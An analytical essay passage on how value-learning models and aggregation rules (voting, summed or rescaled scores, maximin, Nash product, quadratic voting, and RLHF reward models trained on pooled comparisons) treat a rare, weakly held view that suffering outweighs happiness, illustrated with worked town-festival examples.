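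| Group | People | Weights (time, money, comfort) | Choices reproduced | Travelling on business | Going shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.92 | 86.5% | 6% | 9% |
| Time | 88 | 0.70, 0.04, 0.26 | 79.7% | 23% | 3% |
| Money | 38 | 0.05, 0.89, 0.06 | 81.6% | 3% | 16% |

The computer had no data on why people were travelling, so it is encouraging that business travellers were overrepresented in the group that wanted to save time, and shoppers in the group that wanted to save money. Passengers in the money group also had lower incomes than average. With a single group, learning the grounding first and the weights afterwards reproduced only 75.0 percent of choices, compared with 80.7 percent for learning them together.

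The grounding agreed perfectly with the comparisons on each value, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the comparisons came from the researchers' own definitions, not from the passengers. The researchers counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and shorter intervals between trains. In 28 percent of cases, one route was better on only one of these measures, so the definition did not constrain how the computer assigned comfort. The researchers suspect that this is why comfort received all the weight in the single-group model.

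They also trained a model with no named values, which treated all the passengers as one person, as many reward models do. It reproduced about 96 percent of the choices, but they could not recover the three values from it. People's reasons for choosing a train were evidently more complicated than three weighted values. A model with an explicit weight for suffering may similarly have to get some of a person's choices wrong.

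### Firefighters and drivers

The 2026 extension covers decisions with many steps. At each step, the grounding gives the action a number for each value, and the total over all the steps measures how well the whole course of action serves that value. People compare whole courses of action. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also train a policy for each group, which is a rule for choosing actions that score well under the group's weights. As the policies improve, the method collects people's comparisons of new courses of action, because a model that fits the first set of answers may still recommend bad behaviour in situations nobody has judged.

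They tested this on simulated people in two worlds. In one, 15 firefighters with five value systems weighed professionalism against saving lives at any cost. In the other, 28 drivers with fourteen value systems weighed reaching their destination against safety and comfort. On comparisons kept back for testing, the method reproduced 96.8 percent of the firefighters' preferences and 90.8 percent of the drivers'. The 2025 method reproduced 91.5 and 77.1 percent, and its policies were useless in both worlds.

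Simulated people can answer far more questions than real people would. With the paper's settings, the computer asked the simulated drivers about roughly 750,000 pairs in each run, or some 27,000 per driver, while each Swiss passenger answered nine questions. The researchers say that practical use would require fewer questions.

### Finite weights and absolute priorities

None of these simulated people gave one value absolute priority over another, and the models may not be able to represent someone who did. Every weight is positive, so a large enough gain in one value can make up for a loss in any other. In the study of single agents, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe a driver who considers saving time twice as important as saving fuel. A route through the city scores −1.8 for time and −2.0 for fuel, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. With time counted double, the totals are 2 ×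 (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 for the city and 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4 for the motorway, so she takes the motorway even though it is slower.

A driver who gave time absolute priority would go through the city. So would one who weighted time more than 2.67 times as heavily as fuel, because the motorway is 0.8 better on fuel and 0.3 worse on time, and 0.8/0.3 is about 2.67. The same reasoning works for happiness and suffering. Suppose no outcome contains more than M units of happiness, and any two outcomes with different amounts of suffering differ by at least d. If outcome X has less suffering than Y, its lead under the weighted rule H − kS is

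(H(X) − H(Y)) + k(S(Y) − S(X)) ≥ −M + kd.

The lead is positive whenever k is greater than M/d, so the outcome with less suffering ranks higher, however much happiness the other contains. When suffering is equal, k makes no difference and the happier outcome ranks higher. Any k above M/d therefore gives exactly the lexical ranking.

If events in a town never add more than 100 units of happiness and suffering comes in steps of 10, an exchange ratio of 11 is enough to make any increase in suffering outweigh any gain in happiness. As weights that sum to 1, that is about 0.92 for suffering and 0.08 for happiness. If suffering came in steps of 0.01, the ratio would have to exceed 10,000, and the weight on happiness would be less than 0.0001.

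The approximation fails outside those limits. Suppose the town, still using a ratio of 11, considers an event that adds 100 units of happiness and 1 unit of suffering. The event scores 100 − 11 = 89 under the weighted rule, so the town would approve it, but a lexical negative utilitarian would reject it. If happiness has no upper limit, or differences in suffering can be arbitrarily small, every finite ratio ranks some pair of outcomes incorrectly.

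When suffering varies continuously, no formula that gives each outcome a single number, however complicated, can reproduce the lexical view. Each level of suffering would need its own range of numbers, from the number for no happiness to the number for the most happiness, and no two ranges could overlap. Each range would therefore contain a fraction that no other range contained. But a continuous scale has more levels than there are fractions, so these ranges cannot all exist.

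Long sequences of decisions make M larger. In the firefighter world, each action scores between −1 and 1 on professionalism, in increments of 0.1, and a sequence can last 50 steps. Two sequences could therefore differ by up to 100 points on professionalism and by only 0.1 on saving lives. Only a ratio above 1,000, or a weight above 0.999, would safely represent a firefighter who gives absolute priority to saving lives.

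Finite weights are good enough for a lexical view when the options are few and coarse, as they often are in practice. They never quite capture the strict view, because even a tiny weight on happiness breaks ties between outcomes with equal suffering. A lexical threshold view needs an extra value on the list, such as avoiding severe suffering, with its own very large weight.

Choices alone also can't establish that a person gives absolute priority to reducing suffering. A woman who refuses every trade up to a ratio of 1,000 may be a lexical negative utilitarian, or she may accept the trade at 1,001. The training in the 2026 paper tends towards less extreme weights because the researchers treat a clear preference as a 90 percent probability instead of a certainty, which limits the influence of single answers. Once the model scores a person's preferred option about 2.2 points above the alternative,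 widening the gap makes the fit worse.

### A list of values without suffering on it

A model can represent a priority for suffering only if its list of values allows for one. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that the list already exists. According to Liscio and colleagues, general lists from psychology and ethics are too broad for most practical purposes, and methods that consult people about a particular setting usually involve only a few people. If 2 percent of a population hold the strict view, a workshop of twenty has a 67 percent chance of including nobody who holds it. Even if Anna attended, she might talk about her sister and never mention the view.

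If the list leaves out a value, the model attributes people's choices to the values that remain. Suppose a city's list contains health, enjoyment and family, but not reducing suffering, and Anna chooses to fund painkillers over a festival because she wants to reduce suffering. The model will infer that she cares about health and predict that she would rather fund a fitness programme for healthy people than a festival, when she has no reason to prefer either. A similar omission may explain why comfort, the most loosely defined value, received all the weight for the Swiss passengers.

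Liscio and colleagues want people to be able to correct such mistakes. They imagine a citizen, Amber, whose estimated values differ noticeably from those of her society. A software agent works with her to find out why. The list may be missing something she cares about, the computer may have misread her behaviour, or she may disagree that she is unusual. This is a sensible safeguard for people whose main concern is missing from the list, but it would probably miss Anna, because she gives 95 percent of her weight to family and work, on which she resembles everyone else.

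### Choices that never test the exchange ratio

Even with both suffering and happiness on the list, the computer needs choices in which they conflict. Suppose every option that removes a unit of suffering also adds a unit of happiness, as when a hospital saves children from a painful disease. A person with weights of 0.3 for suffering and 0.1 for happiness gains 0.4 from each such unit, as does a person with weights of 0.1 and 0.3. The computer could not tell these two people apart from any number of choices between such hospitals, even though the first has an exchange ratio of 3 and the second has a ratio of one third.

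Values often go together, which can make it harder to learn how much weight a person gives each one. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues found this for drivers' weights on sustainability, comfort and efficiency in a simulated road network based on Shanghai's. Conflicts between reducing suffering and creating happiness are also rare in daily life, so a model that learns from shopping, travel or donations will have few examples of them.

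Researchers can avoid this problem by asking directly about painkillers and festivals, but only if someone thinks of the question. The 2026 method takes its later questions from what the current groups' policies do in the simulated world, with some random actions mixed in. If no group gives priority to reducing suffering, few of these questions are likely to test for that priority.

### Low intensity and careless answers

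Suppose researchers do ask, and a participant picks the painkillers 62 percent of the time. One explanation is that she gives suffering little weight. Another is that she gives it a lot of weight but answers carelessly. To include both, we can add a number b to the formula for how carefully someone chooses:

P(painkillers) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × w × D)).

Here w is her weight for suffering and D is how much better the painkillers are at reducing it. With D = 10, a careful participant with b = 1 and w = 0.05 has a 62 percent chance of choosing the painkillers, and so does a careless one with b = 0.1 and w = 0.5. We can estimate only the product of b and w from these choices. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals from her actions, and Liscio and colleagues cite the known criticism that it cannot estimate her rationality and her values at the same time.

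A third participant might make each choice by tossing a coin. Over nine choices, as many as each Swiss passenger made, she would pick the painkillers six or more times in about a quarter of cases. A test with the usual 5 percent false positive rate and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference would need about 130 choices to tell her apart from someone with a 62 percent chance of picking them. A simulated driver can make that many choices, but few survey participants would.

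A person's choices about other things help to separate a low weight on suffering from carelessness. Someone who is careless about everything will also choose erratically about her family, because b multiplies all her weights. If she is consistent about family and erratic only about suffering, a low weight on suffering is the better explanation. This works only if people are equally careful about every topic. A woman who thinks hard about questions involving her children but rushes through questions about strangers would look like someone who gives strangers' suffering little weight. People probably take the least care over the questions that matter least to them, so the problem is worst for weakly held values.

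The opposite error is also possible, because the real Anna does not waver. If she picks the painkillers ten times out of ten, the logistic model with a weight of 0.05 gives that record a probability of less than 1 percent. Fitting the model will raise her weight for suffering, and her Saturday at the party allows a weight as high as 0.42. The result overstates how much she cares about suffering because her choices are consistent. To correct this, the researchers would have to offer her a great deal of relief for strangers in exchange for a small loss to her family. Anna would refuse even 10 units of relief for a loss of 1 unit to her family, since 0.05 × 10 is less than 0.6, but few surveys include such a question.

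### A small group inside a larger one

Researchers can make up for short questionnaires by pooling the answers of people with the same values. If fifteen people answer nine questions each, they provide 135 answers in total. But the clustering must first place these people in the same group, and several of its features make this less likely when the group is small.

To choose the number of groups, the 2025 paper uses a measure that divides conciseness by the share of preferences the model gets wrong. For the three groups of passengers, that is 0.429/0.155, or about 2.8. Suppose we add a fourth group for the 2 percent of passengers, about eight people, who share an unusual concern. Suppose also that its weights give a different answer from the nearest existing group's on 10 percent of comparisons. The share of preferences the model gets wrong can fall by at most 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, to 0.153.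 Conciseness falls to 0.10, because it depends on the two most similar groups. The score drops to 0.10/0.153, or about 0.65, so the measure strongly favours keeping those eight passengers in the existing groups. The 2026 paper uses a gentler formula, but it too would reject the fourth group, even if the model got all of its members' preferences wrong without the group and all of them right with it.

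The 2025 algorithm did not follow its own measure closely. It used every group the researchers allowed, whether the limit was 2, 3 or as many as 12, because assigning each person to her best group favours representativeness. The researchers then chose three groups, although two had scored best, because two were hardly better than one. Whether a small group stays separate could therefore depend on how many groups the researchers allow and which result they find most useful.

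The 2026 method adds a rule for getting rid of redundant groups. If no weight differs by 0.05 or more between two groups, the computer merges them and everyone joins the larger one. Consider two groups that both give 0.6 to family and 0.35 to work:

| Group | Suffering | Happiness | Exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.025 | 0.025 | 1 |
| Small | 0.045 | 0.005 | 9 |

The largest difference between them is 0.02, so the rule merges the two groups, and the model treats the small group's members as classical utilitarians. The same would happen to Anna's group. Although the cut-off seems negligible for the weights, the rule merges any two groups that agree about everything else and give suffering and happiness a total weight of less than 0.05, however much their exchange ratios differ.

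The simulated drivers had fourteen value systems. In ten runs, the method merged these into between four and six groups and still reproduced 90.8 percent of the drivers' preferences. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that different weights often lead to nearly the same choices, especially in the firefighter world. If so, merging loses little as long as people face the kinds of choices that the researchers tested.

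When a person holds a priority for suffering only weakly, the untested choices matter most. A model that ignores Anna's view will predict most of her choices correctly, but it will be wrong when she votes on a public fund or on the distant future, and a government might consult a model of its citizens' values for such decisions. Even if the model kept her group separate, how much influence the group should have on a decision made for everyone would depend on the rule for combining values.

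## What different rules for combining values do with a rare and weakly held one

Suppose a model treats a town's negative utilitarians as a separate group and correctly estimates how much they care about suffering. The town still needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns everyone's values into one decision. Depending on the rule, this small group can have no influence or a veto.

The town has to choose between three plans for its summer festival. Plan P is an all-night festival beside the hospital, Q is the same festival ending at nine o'clock, and R moves it to a distant field. Everyone agrees on how much happiness and suffering each plan would cause, but ninety residents have an exchange ratio of 1 and ten have a ratio of 4.

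| Plan | Happiness | Suffering | Score of the ninety (ratio 1) | Score of the ten (ratio 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12 | 4 | 8 | −4 |
| Q | 8.5 | 1 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| R | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The ninety rank the plans P, Q, R, and the ten rank them R, Q, P. We can multiply the ten's scores by a number c, which represents how strongly each of them cares compared with each of the ninety. At c = 0.05, each of the ten cares a twentieth as much as each of the others about the festival's effects on people's welfare. If all hundred residents cared equally little, c would be 1.

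### Counting votes and rankings

Under majority vote, each resident names one plan, and a plan wins if more than half of them name it. P wins with 90 votes.

The Borda count uses whole rankings. With three plans, each resident gives 2 points to her favourite, 1 to her next choice and 0 to the last. P wins with 180 points, while Q gets 100 and R gets 20. This method sometimes favours a compromise that is few people's favourite, but Q is everybody's middle choice here, so it always gets 100 points, and P stays ahead until the group of ten grows to half the town.

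Both rules ignore c and how far apart the plans are. The ninety prefer P to Q by only half a point, while the ten prefer Q to P by 8.5, but a ballot records only the order. The ten also could not gain by adopting a more extreme view, because a ratio of 4 million would give the same ranking as a ratio of 4.

### Adding up scores

If the town adds up everyone's scores, P gets 90 × 8 − 10 × 4c = 720 − 40c, Q gets 675 + 45c, and R gets 450 + 50c. Q beats P when c is above about 0.53. R wins only if c is above 45.

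Let x be the share of the town with a ratio of 4. Q then beats P when

c × x/(1 − x) > 1/17.

Rarity and low intensity therefore compound each other. At c = 1, the group needs only 5.6 percent of the town to change the decision. A group of 2 percent would need a c of about 2.9, meaning its members would have to care almost three times as much as everyone else. At c = 0.05, the group would need 54 percent. With 52 percent, R would win a majority vote but lose to P when the town adds up scores.

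Adding up scores also requires a common unit, and the choice of unit can change the result. The scores above give each unit of happiness one point for everyone, and the ten then subtract four points for each unit of suffering. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues instead use weights that sum to 1. With those weights, the ninety give happiness and suffering 0.5 each, and the ten give them 0.2 and 0.8. The ninety's scores for P, Q and R become 4, 3.75 and 2.5, and the ten's become −0.8, 0.9 and 1. With c still at 1, the totals are 352, 346.5 and 235, so P wins instead of Q. No one's values have changed, but the new convention shrinks the ten's scores more than the ninety's, which has the same effect as lowering c to 0.4.

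*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) treats people's scores as comparable only if they can all be expressed in a single unit, and works out when people's preferences allow such a unit. If they don't, a programmer who picks a convention for the weights is also deciding how much the ten count.

### Putting everyone on the same scale

Relative utilitarianism avoids choosing a unit by rescaling each person's scores so that her worst plan gets 0 and her best gets 1, then adding up the rescaled scores. The ninety then score P at 1, Q at 2.5/3 = 0.83 and R at 0. The ten score P at 0, Q at 8.5/9 = 0.94 and R at 1. The totals are 90 for P, 84.4 for Q and 10 for R.

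Rescaling removes intensity, because c multiplies both the gap between two plans and the range that divides it. The ten's scores cover a range of 9 points and the ninety's a range of 3, so rescaling has the same effect as setting c to 1/3. This reduces the ten's influence if they care as much as the others, but increases it if their true intensity is 0.05. On rescaled scores, the group must make up 15 percent of the town to change the decision, however much its members care.

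In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) proposes that a powerful AI system acting on the values of all humans should ask a simulated version of each person to rate possible futures between 0 and 1. The system would then average the ratings, which Hibbard compares to "one person, one vote". He concedes that there is no rigorous basis for adding different people's values, but argues that a system unable to combine them could serve only one person, who would then be a dictator.

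Rescaled scores also depend on which plans are on the list. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) repeats Kenneth Arrow's 1951 point that adding or removing an option that is worse for everyone can change the result. Suppose someone proposes a funfair beside the hospital, with 3 units of happiness and 3 of suffering. Everyone ranks it last, with the ninety valuing it at 0 and the ten at −9. Including it stretches both scales, so the ninety now score Q at 0.94, and the ten score P at 0.36 and Q at 0.96. Adding the funfair therefore makes Q win, with a total of 94.0 to P's 93.6.

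MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, prefer to equalise the variance, or spread, of people's scores, arguing that this is the most plausible way to give everyone an equal say. For the festival, it has the same effect as a c of about 0.32, so P wins again. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) accepts that equal variance gives people equal voting power under certain assumptions, but objects that it can leave one party expecting to lose from a compromise. In the town, the ten would lose from it.

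### The lowest score and the product of scores

Maximin chooses the plan whose lowest score from any resident is highest. At c = 1, the lowest scores are −4 for P, 4.5 for Q and 5 for R, so R wins. At c = 0.05, they are −0.2, 0.225 and 0.25, so R wins again. The ten get their favourite plan even though they hardly care which plan is chosen, and a single resident who shared their view would get it too.

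Under maximin, the ten would lose R if they cared slightly more than the ninety. At c = 1.2, they score Q at 5.4 and R at 6. Q's lowest score is then 5.4, and R's is 5, from the ninety, so maximin picks Q. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) explains that when scores are unscaled, a sum favours the people with the largest scores and maximin favours those with the smallest. A person who cares little has small scores, so maximin treats her as if she were badly off.

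Maximin comes from John Rawls's idea that inequalities should benefit the people who are worst off. But the scores here measure people's opinions of a festival, not how their lives are going. Maximin therefore protects whoever gives a plan the lowest score, who may not be the person who suffers most from it. For example, the patients the music keeps awake may all belong to the ninety and think the festival is worth it.

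The Nash product multiplies everyone's scores together. On the rescaled scores, P's product is zero because the ten score it at 0, and R's is zero because the ninety score it at 0. Q's is positive, so Q wins. Intensity doesn't affect the ranking even without rescaling, because multiplying the ten's scores by c multiplies every plan's product by the same factor.

On a scale that starts at 0, though, anyone can veto a plan by ranking it last. Q would beat P even if only one resident in a million objected to P. But on a scale from 1 to 101, Q wins only if the group makes up more than 3.8 percent of the town. On a scale from 1 to 2, the group needs to make up more than 11.6 percent, so the ten would lose. The bottom of the scale represents what people would have if they reached no agreement, and the scores don't measure how bad that would be.

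| Rule | Winner at c = 1 | Winner at c = 0.05 | Share needed to defeat P at c = 1 | Share needed at c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | P | P | Over 50% | Over 50% |
| Borda count | P | P | Over 50% | Over 50% |
| Sum, one point per unit of happiness | Q | P | 5.6% | 54% |
| Sum, rescaled from 0 to 1 | P | P | 15% | 15% |
| Maximin, unscaled | R | R | One person | One person |
| Nash product, rescaled from 0 to 1 | Q | Q | One person | One person |

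Hibbard considers maximin but rejects it, partly because a few people who stay dissatisfied whatever happens could leave the AI system with no way to improve its score. He prefers to pass each rating through a curve that rises steeply at first and then flattens, so that raising a low rating counts for more than raising a high one. If the curve is the square root, the totals are 90 for P and 91.9 for Q. Q wins, and the group has to make up about 8 percent of the town for this to happen. Hibbard doesn't specify the curve's shape, which determines how small a minority can change the decision.

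### Averaging the weights instead of the scores

The town could also combine people's values before scoring any plan. In *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024) look for a consensus that is as close as possible to everybody's values. If each person i has a ratio rᵢ and a social weight wᵢ, their method chooses the consensus ratio r that minimises

w₁|r₁ − r|ᵖ + w₂|r₂ − r|ᵖ + … + wₙ|rₙ − r|ᵖ.

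The number p determines how much large disagreements count. At p = 1, the consensus is the median, so it matches any view that a majority shares. At p = 2, it is the weighted average. As p increases, the people furthest from the consensus count more, and at p = ∞ the consensus is halfway between the two most extreme views. The social weights then have no effect, so it makes no difference how many people hold each view or how much they care.

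The town can then score the plans with the consensus ratio. P is best if the ratio is below 1.17, Q if it is between 1.17 and 3.5, and R if it is higher. But Lera-Leri and colleagues record how strongly someone prefers one value to another as a number from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is indifference. On a scale like this, a ratio of 1 becomes a weight of 0.5 on suffering, and a ratio of 4 becomes 0.8. With equal social weights, the same views give different results on the two scales.

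| p | Consensus from ratios | Winner | Consensus from weights (as a ratio) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | P | 0.50 (1.00) | P |
| 2 | 1.30 | Q | 0.53 (1.13) | P |
| 3 | 1.75 | Q | 0.575 (1.35) | Q |
| ∞ | 2.50 | Q | 0.65 (1.86) | Q |

The two results at p = 2 match those from adding up scores. Averaging ratios is equivalent to a sum in which each unit of happiness is worth one point to everyone, and averaging weights is equivalent to a sum in which each person's weights add up to 1. If the town averages ratios with c as the ten's social weight, the average passes 1.17 when c is about 0.53, the same figure as before.

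Lera-Leri and colleagues tried the method on 795 residents of a Dutch municipality who had divided 100 points among six energy policies and explained their choices. The researchers used the explanations to estimate which of five values each resident considered relevant to each policy. The most common link, made by 45.2 percent of residents, was between leadership and a policy in which the municipality takes charge. No link had a majority, so at p = 1 the consensus was that no value was relevant to any policy. At p = ∞, every link scored 0.5, because at least one resident made it and at least one didn't.

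At p = 1, a rare value vanishes. At p = ∞, it counts as much as the most popular one, which doesn't help someone trying to find out what the residents think. The average, p = 2, gives each link a weight equal to the share of residents who made it, so a value that 2 percent of people hold gets 0.02.

In another test, Lera-Leri and colleagues compared how much 34 European countries prefer religiosity to permissiveness, weighting each country by its population. The consensus favoured permissiveness at p = 1 and p = 2, with religiosity at 0.444 and 0.495, but religiosity at p = 3 (0.521) and p = ∞ (0.580). The p = ∞ figure is halfway between the Czech Republic's 0.22 and the 0.94 of Georgia, which had the strongest preference for religiosity. The populations of Germany and France have no effect on it.

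The researchers don't recommend a particular p. They suggest that decision-makers plot how the consensus changes with p and look at how far the consensus is from the average person and from the person furthest from it. This shows the trade-off, but it also lets whoever chooses p see in advance which side will win.

### One absolute view among a hundred

A lexical view can dominate an average even if only one person holds it. Suppose 99 residents have a ratio of 1, and one resident, Eva, thinks no amount of happiness can make up for any suffering. To include her in the average, the town has to give her a finite ratio. If it uses 1,000, the average is (99 + 1,000)/100 = 10.99, and R wins easily even though the other 99 residents oppose it.

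The number 1,000 is arbitrary, since any ratio above 3.5 gives Eva's ranking of the three plans. But with a ratio of 8, the average would be 1.07 and P would win. The town's decision therefore depends on how someone chose to approximate "no amount", and nothing Eva says or does about these plans could show which number is right.

Adding up scores has the same problem, and a low personal intensity (c) doesn't reliably prevent it if the scores it multiplies can be arbitrarily large. At a ratio of 1,000, Eva scores P at −3,988 and Q at −991.5. If her c is 0.05, the totals are about 593 for P, 693 for Q and 495 for R, so Eva still changes the result from P to Q. At a ratio of 10,000, R wins.

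Philosophers call this swamping or fanaticism, and discuss it mostly when asking how one person should act when she is unsure which moral theory is true. A popular proposal is to weight each theory's score by the theory's probability and add up the results. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) notes that critics consider this proposal vulnerable to fanaticism, because an unlikely theory with enormous stakes can determine the choice. When the same method is applied to a town, the share of people who hold a view replaces the probability.

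Several other rules prevent swamping. The median ratio stays at 1. If the town averages weights instead of ratios, Eva gives suffering a weight of 1, the average is 0.505, and P wins. Rescaling her scores to run from 0 to 1 also leaves her with one vote in a hundred. But under these rules, her conviction counts for only slightly more than a ratio of 4, or no more. Eva could fairly complain that this misrepresents her view that the exchange is never acceptable. Her neighbours could reply that any rule that represented her view literally would let her decide everything.

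### Which compromises people prefer

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested whether people prefer the option with the highest sum or the highest Nash product. Participants imagined three equally large groups and three health policies, and chose the policy that was "the best compromise". In one scenario, one policy would cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and by $101 for each of the other two, while another would cut it by $51 for everyone. The unequal policy has the higher sum, 203 to 153, but the equal one has the higher product, 132,651 to 10,201.

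Participants mostly chose the policy with the higher Nash product. In the main set of scenarios where the rules led to different choices, between 145 and 165 of 216 answers matched the product when participants saw charts of the outcomes, and between 24 and 38 matched the sum. Without charts, 116 answers matched the product and 37 the sum. Participants also preferred the product to maximin where those two differed, so they did not simply want to help whichever group gained least.

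The charts seem to have mattered a great deal. When the sum and the product agreed on the best policy, participants without charts chose it in only 56 of 132 cases, not far above the 44 expected from guessing. The participants were also unusual, since all were experienced online workers in the United States and only about a fifth of those who took a chart-reading test passed it.

The results are weak evidence about rare moral views, because Moore and colleagues did not vary the size of the groups. Someone who would protect a third of the population from being left out might not do the same for one person in fifty. The outcomes were also benefits, such as shorter waits or longer lives, and every group gained something. Participants might be less generous to a group whose members lose nothing but disapprove of what other people enjoy.

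Moore and colleagues gave the same scenarios to several language models, with written calculations instead of charts. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, preferred the Nash product even more strongly than people did. But in the main set, when both rules agreed on the best policy, GPT-4 chose it no more often than chance unless its instructions included the calculation for the product. It could work out the sums and products when asked, so arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle. Claude 3 performed similarly, and smaller models were closer to guessing. These models are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

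The choice between the two rules often makes no difference. Moore and colleagues applied both to Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset that lists the values for and against various actions. The rules gave different verdicts in 1,521 of 98,694 cases, or about 1.5 percent. In one of these, a man wants to help a friend by sending flowers to the friend's girlfriend in the friend's name. The sum gave a verdict against sending them, and the product gave one in favour.

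### Letting people pay for votes

Any rule that uses intensity needs a way to measure it. If the town asked the ten how much they care, they could say that c is 100. A model can estimate intensity from people's other choices, but those estimates are least reliable for weakly held values. Quadratic voting, which the economists Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl developed, makes people give something up to express a strong preference.

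Each voter gets the same number of credits to spend on votes across many issues. On any one issue, n votes cost n² credits, so 2 votes cost 4 credits and 3 cost 9. Because each further vote on an issue costs more than the last, a voter does better to spread her credits than to spend them all on the issue she cares about most, as she would if every vote cost 1 credit. If her votes are equally likely to matter on every issue, she should buy votes on each in proportion to how much she cares about it.

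Suppose Anna gives reducing suffering a weight of 0.05, family 0.6 and work 0.35, and has 100 credits to spend on a ballot with one issue of each kind. She should buy about 0.7 votes on suffering, 8.6 on family and 5.0 on work, spending about 0.5, 74 and 25 credits. Buying more votes on suffering would reduce her influence over her family's interests, so her ballot shows how strongly she cares about suffering, which an interview might not.

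Suppose the festival is one of many issues in the town, and each resident buys one vote for every point by which she prefers one plan to the other. Between P and Q, the ninety each buy half a vote for P, or 45 votes in total. If c is 1, each of the ten buys 8.5 votes for 72 credits, and Q wins by 85 votes to 45. If c is 0.5, each buys 4.25 votes for 18 credits, and P wins by 45 to 42.5. The outcome changes when c is about 0.53, as it does when the town adds up scores, but here nobody has to estimate c.

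This works only if the ballot includes other things that people care about. If the festival were the only issue, the credits would have no other use, so everyone would spend all 100 on 10 votes. P would win by 900 to 100, as under majority vote. If the only question were whether people should settle other planets in a thousand years, Anna would cast as many votes as someone who cared about nothing but suffering.

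Quadratic voting is also easier to manipulate than an ordinary election. One person needs 64 credits to cast eight votes, but eight people casting one vote each need only 8 credits in total. A small group could gain influence by paying outsiders to vote with it, or by registering the same person under several names. Voters also have to know how much they care about each issue to divide their credits sensibly, and few people have had to decide how much the suffering of strangers matters to them compared with that of their own families.

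## What happens in reward models trained on pooled comparisons

Companies that train chatbots rarely pick a rule for combining people's values, but their training methods apply one anyway. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters read two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Engineers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score, and then adjust the chatbot until its answers score highly.

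Engineers usually train a reward model on pooled choices from many raters, and the model's input doesn't include who made each choice. If Anna and Ben disagree about an answer, the model still gives it a single score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the model's input. A rater's identity is hidden context, and so are the rater's instructions if the engineers mix data from raters who followed different ones.

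### From wins to scores

The training typically uses the logistic choice model, but with one set of scores for everybody. Let p(a, b) be the share of comparisons between options a and b in which raters chose a, and let u(a) be the score of a. Training looks for scores whose predicted probabilities match these shares as closely as possible. A small penalty on large scores keeps an option that wins every comparison from getting an infinite score.

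At the best fit, no small change to any score can improve the match. For every option a, this means that

predicted wins of a + m × u(a) = actual wins of a,

where the actual wins are the sum of p(a, b) over all the other options b, the predicted wins are the same sum with the model's probabilities, and m is a small positive number that comes from the penalty. The left side increases with u(a). An option with more actual wins must therefore have a higher score.

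The Borda count ranks options by their wins against all the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model produces exactly this ranking if the engineers have unlimited data, raters compare every pair equally often, and the scores can take any values. Real training only approximates these conditions, because the data are limited, some kinds of answers come up more often than others, and a neural network cannot set each answer's score independently.

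### The festival in pooled comparisons

In the town with three festival plans, the ninety prefer P to Q by 0.5 points, and the ten prefer Q to P by 8.5c points, where c is the ratio of the ten's intensity to the ninety's. Suppose the residents compare P with Q many times and choose as the logistic model predicts. Each of the ninety then picks P 62 percent of the time. Each of the ten picks P 15 percent of the time if c is 0.2, and almost never if c is 1.

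| Intensity of the ten (c) | Pooled share choosing P | Share of the town needed for Q to win | Share needed if the town adds up scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 54% | 54% |
| 0.2 | 0.58 | 26% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.56 | 20% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 0.56 | 20% | 0.6% |

Raising c from 0.2 to 1 makes the ten care five times as much, but the pooled share only falls from 0.58 to 0.56. However strongly raters feel, the most they can do is choose Q every time, and at c = 1 the ten already do. So P gets the higher reward, although adding up everyone's scores would favour Q.

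At c = 0.05, pooling and adding up scores give almost the same result. The logistic curve is nearly straight when the gap between two scores is small, so a rater's chance of choosing an option rises roughly in proportion to how much she prefers it. If the logistic model is right, pooling gives weakly held values about as much influence as adding up scores would, but gives less influence to a minority with very strong preferences.

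The result depends on that "if", because the data reflect how strongly people feel only when their choices vary. If every resident always chose the plan they scored higher, P would win 90 percent of comparisons at any c, and Q would need the support of half the town to win. The ten could gain by answering more firmly than they feel. At c = 0.05, they pick P about 40 percent of the time when they answer honestly. If they always picked Q, P's share would fall from 0.60 to 0.56, and a group that did this would need to make up only 20 percent of the town to win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that the Borda count gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences.

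The ten can decide the outcome when the majority has only a weak preference. Suppose a worse band means that P produces 11.6 units of happiness instead of 12. The ninety now prefer P by only 0.1 points, so they choose it 52.5 percent of the time and their votes almost cancel out. At c = 1, the pooled share for P falls to 0.47 and Q wins, even though ninety of the hundred residents still prefer P. Q also wins at c = 0.2.

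### The other options on the list

Adding plans to the list can also make the reward model rank the ten's preferred plan, Q, first. Suppose nobody wavers, and the town adds nine more plans to P, Q and R, each with 6 units of happiness and 1 of suffering. The ninety score each new plan at 5, below both P and Q. At c = 1, the ten score each at 2, below Q but above P. Across all comparisons, P now has 9.9 wins and Q has 10.0, so the reward model ranks Q first, although P still beats Q in 90 percent of their direct comparisons.

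The Borda count reflects the ten's strong dislike of P because nine other plans lie between Q and P in their ranking. But it counts plans, so the result would be the same if the ten cared a tenth as much. An engineer could therefore change how a reward model ranks two answers by changing which other answers the raters see.

### What comparisons can't reveal

Siththaranjan and colleagues compare the Borda count with the average of all raters' scores. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise high school students on college admissions, and most of its customers have high incomes. These customers slightly prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, which is US aid for low-income students. The reward model learns to score those answers higher, although mentioning the grant matters a great deal to the few students who need it. The average of all raters' scores would favour mentioning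 it.

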